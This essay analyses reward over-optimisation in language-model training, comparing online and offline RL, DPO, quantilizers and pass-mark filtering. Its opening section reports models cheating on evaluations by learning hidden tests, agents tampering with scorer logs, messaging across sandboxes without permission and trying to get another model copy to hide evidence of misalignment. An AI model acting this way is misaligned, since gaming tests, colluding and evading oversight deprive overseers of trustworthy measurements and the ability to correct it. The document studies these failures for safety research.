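The most capable models now cheat often enough to make measurements of their abilities unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, the model found ways to learn about hidden tests or get the expected answer.

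The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. METR's usual rule counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because few of the long tasks then had any results. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

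These scores came from an evaluation and were not used to train the model. But a developer who used similar tasks for RL and missed the cheating would reward it. Going by the scores alone, the developer would also believe the model could handle tasks more than twenty times as long as those it completed honestly.

METR found one thing reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour in its internal use of the model, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR warned that the reverse would not be reassuring. If future models cheat less visibly, they may have become more honest or may have learned to avoid detection, and an outside evaluator could not tell which. The incidents that OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. (METR worked under a confidentiality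 agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its text before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also began with an evaluation. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on a cybersecurity test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with its logs. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, although each was supposed to be working in its own sandbox.

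The agents' effort to satisfy the scorer resembles what Cotra called playing the training game. Because the incident happened during an evaluation, it doesn't show whether RL taught them to do this or whether they would have treated a training reward the same way. But it is now hard to deny that models reason about how they are scored.

Anthropic has had related problems with its own models. In its assessment of their cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as what it later found. It could not identify a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, and it suspects that improved RL and alignment training are the reason. If so, better RL environments can reduce the problem even while audits miss part of it.

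### How far ahead the learners were

None of these studies trained a model that was smarter than every available overseer. Gao's experiment had the widest gap between learner and rater, but its policies were weak by later standards, and a larger reward model was available to catch the errors. Wen's participants were at a disadvantage because their time was limited, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it helped to train. GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were far more capable, but nobody was training them at the time, and people later established that they had cheated.

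Some of this is unavoidable, because researchers need to know the right answers to count a rater's mistakes. They can only run such experiments where some person, program or larger model can still judge the learner. The best they can do is widen the gap in ability between the rater and the learner, keep a separate reliable judge to check the results, and see whether failures increase steadily or suddenly.

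## Is online training riskier than offline training?

Dearnaley ranks online RL as the riskiest way to align a smarter model, because the model can learn to produce any kind of answer that the rater misjudges. But online training could also be safer than offline training, because an online rater scores what the model currently does and can penalise a bad habit soon after it appears, whereas a fixed dataset contains no ratings of habits that develop later. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, comparing the model's current answers can reveal ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons hide, but only in answers the model produces.

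Both effects are real. Which one matters more depends largely on how well the rater judges the new answers.

### An answer that nobody rated

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the fixed data says only that A is better than B. The DPO loss depends on how much more likely A has become relative to B. C's probability does not appear in it, so the two trained policies in this table have exactly the same loss:

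| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Both policies give A three times as often as B, but Policy 2 nearly always gives an answer that nobody has rated. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* has a similar example in which the data contains two conflicting verdicts on A and B. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy almost always gives an unrated answer, C. A real prompt has an enormous number of unrated answers that the policy could drift toward in this way.

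The loss allows the drift but does not require it. If a policy stored a separate number for each answer, DPO would raise A's number, lower B's and leave C's alone. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update that makes B less likely can make C more likely. The same paper tested this with a small network that chose paths through a tree. The training data contained a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, made both of those paths less likely and shifted substantial probability to paths outside the data. Tang and colleagues saw a related effect in language models, where even the preferred answers in the data became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs.

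An online method would sample C about once in five answers at the start, and the rater would score it. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. With β = 0.5, the policy that maximises the RL objective gives C 0.8 percent of the time if the rater scores it −1. If the rater wrongly scores it 2, the policy gives C 76 percent of the time.

So C can become common in either setting. Online, it rises because the rater overrates it, whereas offline its rise doesn't depend on how the rater would have scored it. The online case is much more worrying if the answers that a weak rater overrates tend to be deceptive. Offline training can also amplify mistakes already in the data. If people slightly favour long answers, for example, DPO can teach a model to write answers longer than any they compared.

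### Comparing the two at equal drift

Tang and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024. An 11-billion-parameter model, standing in for human judges, labelled pairs of answers from four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from these pairs. In the online runs, the researchers first trained a rater of the same size on the pairs, then used it to compare new answers from the policy. Both used IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the better and the worse answer, whereas DPO always favours a wider one.

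The 11-billion-parameter judge then compared each policy's answers with those of a strong baseline. With both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy drifted from the reference model, much as in Gao's curves. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a narrower one for the other two. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

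This is strong evidence against a general rule that online training over-optimises more than offline training. However, the problem Dearnaley describes did appear. The rater became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the rater's training data, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why the win rate eventually fell.

Offline training doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also from 2024, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 judge the results. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs were at their best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse, even though no reward model was scoring their new answers. The largest models were less prone to this, and the largest one trained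 with IPO hardly over-optimised. The study had no online runs, so it cannot show which setting is worse.

### Why fixed data falls behind

The online rater in Tang's experiment learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy, so it had no extra information about what people want. To test whether online training succeeded because it covers a wider range of answers, the researchers saved everything an online run had generated and used it as a fixed dataset. In its original order, this data reproduces the online run exactly. After thorough shuffling, it was little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to come from roughly the current version of the model.

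Answer quality did not explain the gap either. Offline policies trained on very good answers from the final online policies still had low win rates. Offline training worked better on pairs with at least one answer from the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. It proves a limit on how efficiently any method can learn preferences if it samples only from the starting model, and finds an exponential advantage for methods that sample from the current model.

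Tang's experiment had an exception that matters for Dearnaley's recipe. When the researchers used ordinary SFT on the better answer of each pair, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as training online. Supervised training may therefore need no online sampling if it has the right examples, although in this experiment it took an online run to produce them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the way offline methods keep a policy near the reference model. Let ρ measure how far the policy has shifted toward the better answer relative to the worse one:

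$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Early in training, when ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\ln 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The middle term pushes the policy toward the better answer, and the squared term restrains it. If both answers come from the current policy, reducing the average of ρ² has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence. If they come from a fixed dataset, the squared term restrains the policy only on the answers in that dataset. In the three-answer example, ρ is the natural logarithm of 3 for both policies, so the squared term restrains them equally, even though Policy 1 has a KL divergence of 0.10 from the reference model and Policy 2 has one of 1.39.

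Nguyen and colleagues also worked through a case with four possible answers. When β was small and the policy had moved far from the reference model, the squared term could push the policy further away.

Their remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that compares how likely the current policy and the reference model are to write the two answers. Under Policy 2, the pair A and B would have a weight of about 0.002, so it would barely affect training. The researchers tested this on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With weak KL penalties, most earlier offline methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version levelled off or kept improving. This supports their explanation, although they did not compare the method with online training. Much like stopping early, the weighting can keep the policy from drifting further toward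 C, but it provides no information about whether C is a good answer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why training a separate reward model should help. They proved that online and offline training produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, however, online DPO did better than offline DPO, even though both used the same loss, starting model and number of updates. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed about that size when the researchers used only part of the data.

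One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Online training takes advantage of this by looking only for policies that a fairly simple judge would rate best.

To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues chose tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. They first limited summaries to two words, and online training's lead shrank to about one point at most. They then rewarded summaries for sharing words, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. To judge this reliably, a model would have to know the human-written summary, and then it could write it out. Online training gave no advantage on this task.

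The result fits Leike's assumption that judging is often easier than doing. It also suggests that online training would lose this advantage if judging a smarter model's work were as hard as producing it. These experiments don't show whether online training would then be worse, because their labels came from a competent judge.

Only part of online training's advantage comes from sampling new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) found that a separate reward model picked out the best and worst answers better than a policy trained with DPO on the same comparisons. Training a policy offline on the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels raised the average win rate from 63 to 68 percent. That is about halfway to the 73 percent reached by iterative DPO, which generates new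 answers in each round.

### When the ratings are bad

Online training's advantages make it better at learning what the rater prefers, which is a drawback if the rater prefers the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some of the labels before training. They used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the true judge, and ran iterative DPO for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to every prompt, and a separate reward model, trained on the partly reversed labels, picked the best and worst answers for DPO.

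| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| 30 percent | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 45 percent | 37.6% | 11.3% |

With 45 percent of labels reversed, the offline policy beat the starting model 52 percent of the time, so training had hardly changed its quality. The iterative policy beat the starting model only 17 percent of the time. Its average win rate against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers also fell with every round, from 19 to 13 to 11 percent. Random scores from the reward model should not have made the answers so much worse. The highest and lowest scores probably reflected errors in the reward model that each round of training amplified.

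Of these comparisons, this one most clearly supports Dearnaley's ranking, and it also shows how much the ranking depends on the rater. Error rates near 45 percent are plausible, since the hurried people in Wen's study were wrong at least that often after RL. But their errors were consistent rather than random, which could be worse for both methods.

Offline training also did better in *CroCo* (2026), which trains models on preferences between their own answers. With the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, offline DPO improved the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit features that a separate reward model overvalued. In offline training, the same reward model labelled the data once and did not score the policy's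 later answers. The difference in scores is small, but the feedback loop *CroCo* describes is the kind of failure that Dearnaley expects.

### How far online training moves a model

Dearnaley considers supervised training the safest method, but it can change a model more than online RL does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with online RL by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The online RL rewarded only correct results and had no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL-trained model had kept more of its other abilities, as measured by six unrelated benchmarks. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

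The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models.

The image experiment illustrates the reason. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to say whether it was even or odd, and any digit with the same parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and answers "4" half the time, "8" a tenth of the time and an odd number otherwise. RL reinforces the correct answers it already gives, so it might end up answering "4" 83 percent of the time and "8" 17 percent, a KL divergence of 0.5 from where it started. SFT on examples labelled "8" would teach it always to answer "8", which is equally correct but has a KL divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues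 proved that, under certain conditions, online RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends up at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one.

Further experiments tested whether RL's advantage came from learning from wrong answers. An online method that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones forgot about as little as ordinary RL. An offline method that learned from both right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. So the difference came from whether the model had written the answers itself. However, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved old abilities as well as RL did, and in the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence did better than RL.

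This counts against the idea that SFT is always the gentler method, especially when the examples are unlike anything the model would write. But the rewards in these experiments were reliable, and the models were small. The benchmarks mostly measured abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would stay aligned.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model could adopt an exploit almost completely and still be closer to its reference model than a well-behaved model is. If a model goes from using an exploit in 1 percent of its answers to using it in 99 percent, and changes in no other way, the KL divergence is only about 4.5. Nguyen's weighted method levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 while producing good summaries.

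### Testing the disputed case

Most of these comparisons involve summaries, chat or questions with known answers, where a larger model or a program could judge the results. The policy usually wasn't much more capable than its rater. Tang and colleagues came closest to testing a much more capable policy when they trained policies with up to 11 billion parameters against a 770-million-parameter rater. Online training still did better than offline training, although its lead shrank slowly as the policies grew. But a smaller model can judge summaries competently, and a summary gives a clever policy few opportunities to deceive its rater.

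The evidence so far is enough to reject the claim that online training is generally riskier than offline training. It doesn't show which is safer when the model can mislead its rater in ways the rater can't detect.

Programming would be a good place to test whether online training is riskier. Researchers could use a weak rater that reads the code and runs a few simple tests, then evaluate the trained models with a thorough set of tests kept out of training. They could train one copy of a model with SFT on programs the rater approved, another with offline DPO and a third with online RL. They would then repeat the experiment with more capable models and the same rater.

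The rater should have several known flaws. The fixed data would include examples of some exploits and leave out others, including some that a model is unlikely to find without reasoning about the rater. This would show whether models trained online find exploits that models trained offline miss, and how often models trained offline start writing bad programs for unrelated reasons. Researchers should compare the methods at equal KL divergence and at equal performance on the thorough tests, since a method can look safe because it has taught the model very little.

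In a second online group, overseers should regularly check new programs and retrain the rater. Online training's main advantage is supposed to be that overseers can correct new behaviour, but Tang, Swamy and Zhang all kept their reward models fixed once online training began.

The most important result would be the share of faulty programs that the rater accepts. If that share rises faster under online RL than under offline training as the models become more capable, Dearnaley's ranking is right for the case he cares about. If online RL still does better when the rater makes frequent and consistent mistakes, the ranking is wrong. Zhang's results suggest that online RL will do worse once the ratings are bad enough. Researchers would then need to find out how bad that is, and whether overseers with AI assistance can keep the ratings above that level.

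## Does aiming for "good enough" prevent over-optimisation?

Dearnaley's labelling recipe replaces the rater's score with a pass mark, so a model gains nothing by making an answer look better than good enough. The idea comes from economics, where the standard model of a decision-maker was someone who knows the options, ranks them consistently and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned whether this "economic man" was realistic. He proposed satisficing, which means searching for an option that reaches an aspiration level instead of the best one.

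In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research on the idea. They found that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which economists call risk. It can be highly effective under uncertainty, when these are unknown. Training a model against a rater whose flaws nobody can list is closer to uncertainty. But Simon was describing how people search among options, and how well satisficing works for a language model depends heavily on where the acceptable answers come from.

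### The effect of a pass mark

Suppose a reference model writes answers to a prompt and a rater accepts or rejects each one. Let *a(y)* be the chance that the rater accepts answer *y*. If the developer keeps only the accepted answers, their distribution is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)$$

Here *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. Conditional training is meant to produce this distribution when someone asks the finished model for text labelled "good". Since *a(y)* is at most 1, no answer can become more than 1/*Z* times as likely as it was before.

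For example, if the rater accepts 10 percent of the reference model's answers, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely. A harmful answer that the reference model gives once in 100,000 tries, and that the rater always wrongly accepts, will appear at most once in 10,000 tries. This limit doesn't depend on how clever the rater is, so it holds even for an answer that could fool every overseer. By contrast, with ordinary scores and β = 0.1, if the rater overrates an answer by one point, RL could make that answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others.

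The same reasoning limits the average harm. If *c(y)* is the harm that answer *y* does, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]=\sum_y \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)}{Z}\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]$$

So a pass mark gives real protection if the reference model is rarely harmful and a reasonable share of its answers pass.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule of this kind called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to choosing the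 highest-scoring action the person might ever take.

Taylor's bound on harm follows from the inequality above. The rule accepts exactly the top fraction, so *Z* equals *q*. Sampling from the top 10 percent therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1 percent causes at most a hundred times. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

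Best-of-N sampling with N = 10 has the same worst case as a 10 percent quantilizer, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the ten sampled, and the chance of that is at most ten times its original probability. On average, the chosen answer ranks at about the 91st percentile of the reference model's answers, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. Taking the highest-scoring answer is therefore fairly safe when there are ten to choose from, but not when there are ten billion.

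One objection to satisficing is that an agent could reach its target by building a maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such actions are rare in the trusted distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee applies. He divided an action's true value into the score, *U*, and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and trusted actions have an average hidden loss of at most *k*, then

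$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

With *k* = 0.01, the hidden loss is at most 0.1 when *q* is 0.1, but it can reach 10 when *q* is 0.001. A smaller *q* is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than the possible loss.

The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. Suppose half of a person's actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half have hidden harms of the same size. These cancel on average, so the person looks safe to copy. But a quantilizer would choose only harmful actions if its score happened to rank them highest. Carey proved that only plain imitation has a guarantee in this case. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that this case is the right description of a fully general autonomous agent, because such an agent's actions can have complex effects far into the future.

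Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. An agent that earned points for moving a car to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than these agents at the intended goal in all three tasks.

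However, the hopping task was the only one where a quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A lack of data may be one reason, since the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four. Selecting good examples prevented the worst exploits in these tests but improved little on copying people.

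Supervised finetuning on the top fraction of a model's answers only approximates a quantilizer, because the model has to generalise from the answers it sees. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Getting the same result from RL

To test the equivalence that Dearnaley claims between his recipe and offline RL, give every accepted answer a reward of 1 and every rejected answer a reward of 0, and assume that the rater always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The exact solution of the RL objective becomes

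$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{1/\beta} & \text{if the rater accepts } y\\[2pt] \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) & \text{if the rater rejects } y\end{cases}$$

All accepted answers get the same multiplier, so they keep their original proportions. As β approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear, leaving the filtered distribution above. If the rater accepts 10 percent of answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives accepted answers 99.96 percent of the time. If the rater accepts only one in a million, the optimal policy at the same β gives accepted answers about 2 percent of the time, and β has to fall to about 0.05 before it gives them almost always.

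If a rater accepts answer *y* with probability *a(y)*, rather than always or never, setting the reward to ln *a(y)* with β = 1 again gives the filtered distribution exactly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains the general pattern. The reference model acts as the prior in Bayes' rule, the reward acts as the evidence, and RL with a KL penalty approximates the updated distribution.

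An example that Nguyen and colleagues used for another purpose shows the effect of a pass mark. Their reference model gives four answers with probabilities of 50, 10, 10 and 30 percent, and the answers earn rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0 respectively. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the second answer 99.98 percent of the time. If the developer instead counts every reward of at least 0.5 as a pass, the policy gives the first answer 83 percent of the time and the second 17 percent. If the second answer's high score is a mistake, the pass mark makes the policy give that answer much less often.

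Dearnaley is right about the equivalence, but it also holds for online RL with a KL penalty. Both methods have the same target distribution and differ in how they reach it.

Without the penalty, every policy that gives only accepted answers earns the maximum reward, including one that gives only answers the rater accepts by mistake. The protection against this comes from staying close to the reference model, not from the pass-fail reward itself.

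It helps that training starts at the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, online RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the filtered distribution. But the simple update rule from the case for RL doesn't always lead there, because it raises the logits of common answers more than those of rare ones. If two accepted answers start with probabilities of 20 and 10 percent, the first answer's logit rises twice as much, so its lead grows. A mistake that starts out common can therefore crowd out rarer correct answers, even though the rater scores them all the same.

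A low standard doesn't prevent exploitation either. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests, and people still accepted more of the wrong programs after RL.

### When success is rare

Now consider a request for something new, such as the untried business plan that Byrnes had in mind. Suppose the reference model writes a plan that would really succeed once in a billion tries, and a plan that would fail but fools the rater once in 100,000. The rater is impressively accurate, with one wrong acceptance per 100,000 plans. Yet about 9,999 of every 10,000 accepted plans are failures:

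$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-5}+10^{-9}}\approx 0.9999$$

For even half of the accepted plans to be real successes, the rater could wrongly accept at most one plan in a billion. This applies to both conditional training and pass-fail RL with a small KL penalty, because both aim for the same distribution of accepted plans.

The example shows why the definition of "good enough" matters. A quantilizer accepts a fixed fraction of answers, which limits how much it can amplify a mistake but does not guarantee quality, since the top 10 percent of ordinary business plans are still ordinary. Dearnaley's recipe uses a fixed standard instead, so the acceptance rate depends on the prompt. Most answers to an easy prompt pass, and the filter changes little. On a very hard prompt, which is the kind people will want to give a very capable model, almost nothing passes, and the filter can make a mistake thousands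 of times as common.

To see what happens as the standard rises, suppose that the quality of the reference model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality, contains a trick that makes it pass any standard.

| Pass mark | Answers accepted | Accepted because of the trick | Average quality of accepted answers |
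|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.013% | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.010% | 99.7% | 0.01 |

As the pass mark goes up, quality rises and then falls, much as in Gao's experiments. Nothing here maximises the score, but raising the pass mark is still a form of optimisation. A developer can avoid the fall by setting the mark at 3 or below, but only if someone knows roughly how often the trick works, and overseers who can't detect the trick have no direct way to find out.

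A commenter on the quantilization post suggested pass-fail pay for teachers as a comparison. If teachers earn a bonus whenever their students' test scores reach a certain level, good teachers who care about real learning have little reason to teach to the test, because they expect to reach that level anyway. Weak teachers still have a strong reason to do so, because they are unlikely to reach it otherwise.

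The post's author pointed out that quantilization is more like hiring. If a school picks at random from existing teachers with good results, fake performance is limited to what is already in the pool. If the teachers change their behaviour in response to the test, there may be no such limit. Supervised training on a fixed collection resembles hiring from the existing pool, while online RL with a weak KL penalty resembles telling the teachers how to earn the bonus.

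### Repeating the filter

With a fixed and consistent pass mark, filtering a second time changes nothing in theory. Every answer from the filtered distribution already passes, so *Z* is 1. But if the developer keeps the top 10 percent in each round, the pass mark rises and the increases in probability multiply. After three rounds, an answer can be a thousand times as likely as it was at the start. After five rounds, a harmful answer with an initial probability of one in 100,000 could account for nearly all of the model's output.

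Even a fixed standard can have a growing effect if the rater is inconsistent. In the earlier flattery example, each round of filtering doubled the odds of a flattering answer. A neural network also learns the features that accepted answers share, rather than the exact list of those answers. It then writes new answers with those features, some of which will fail, so the next round of filtering still has an effect. The 1/*Z* limit applies to the ideal distribution, so a trained model can exceed it.

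Long tasks raise a similar problem, because MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent picks from the top 10 percent of actions at every step. A harmful action that needs only one step becomes at most ten times as likely in any given situation. But a harmful plan that needs five particular steps could become 100,000 times as likely, since each step can multiply its probability by ten. Picking from the top 10 percent of complete attempts instead keeps the limit at ten for the whole plan, but the developer then has to generate and judge many attempts, which may be expensive if each takes a week.

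### Extreme errors

The size of a rater's errors matters as well as their frequency. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models scores as true quality plus an error. Its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence and being no better than it in true quality.

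For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². One answer in a trillion then has an error of more than a million points. If a policy instead gives such answers once in every 100,000, its average score rises by about 20 points. The KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.00015, and 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same kind as before.

This shows that targeting an average score is a poor way to satisfice. A developer who asked for an average improvement of 20 points, and no more, could get this policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the benefit of a higher average doesn't help, because a policy can reach the limit through a few extreme errors and then gain more by moving back toward the reference model. Limiting the reward for each answer does prevent the problem, because under a pass-fail rule an answer mistakenly scored at a million points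 counts no more than one that barely passes.

This limit is a drawback where the real stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If the reward for each result has a fixed maximum and minimum, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

They also considered a rule that keeps every answer that scores above a threshold, which they say could represent a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random. If the error is independent of true quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the reference model's level, as in the table above. If the error is independent of quality but has very light tails, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

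The independence assumption matters because light-tailed errors can still cause over-optimisation if they depend on an answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a rater whose scores are noisy for answers of roughly average quality and exact for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only for bias would find nothing wrong. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted answers are average ones scored too high by chance, because such errors are more common than excellent answers.

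To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models. They also used one of these reward models to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, though one result on random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would be exploiting the reward model very inefficiently, gaining less than 0.03 points for a KL divergence of about 13.

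This is reassuring about those reward models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. But light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality. Features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

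### Stopping early and penalising drift more strongly

A developer can also apply "good enough" to training itself, by stopping before the score reaches its maximum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when this helps. The researchers trained agents in many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, using rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, so over-optimisation was common but did not occur in most cases.

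They explain this geometrically. Each policy visits situations and takes actions with certain frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, which still increases the measured reward but may reduce the true reward.

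Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive an early stopping method that provably avoids the fall. A small change to the policy improves the true reward if it points within 90 degrees of the true direction. If the developer knows that the measured direction is at most 30 degrees off, any change within 60 degrees of the measured direction must be an improvement. The developer should stop once the only remaining changes are outside that range. Setting the 30-degree limit requires an estimate of how wrong the rater can be, which is hard to obtain when the overseers can't see the rater's mistakes. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the fall was less severe for myopic agents, which give less weight to later rewards. This fits the idea behind MONA.

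Another approach is to replace the KL penalty with one that rises faster when rare answers become common. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1$$

For a consistent filter with acceptance rate *Z*, the KL divergence is ln(1/*Z*) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/*Z* − 1. At an acceptance rate of one in ten, they are 2.3 and 9. At one in a million, they are 14 and almost a million. The policy that gained 20 points from extreme errors had a KL divergence of 0.00015, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100. More generally, the average harm can rise by at most

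$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(c)}$$

where the variance measures how much harm varies among the reference model's answers. The limit is useful only if this variance is finite and reasonably small. Audrey Huang and colleagues built the chi-squared penalty into a variant of DPO in 2024.

The stronger penalty makes rare discoveries as difficult as rare exploits. Suppose training raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion business plan to 1 percent. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. A developer who sets the penalty high enough to block every rare exploit will block the plan too.

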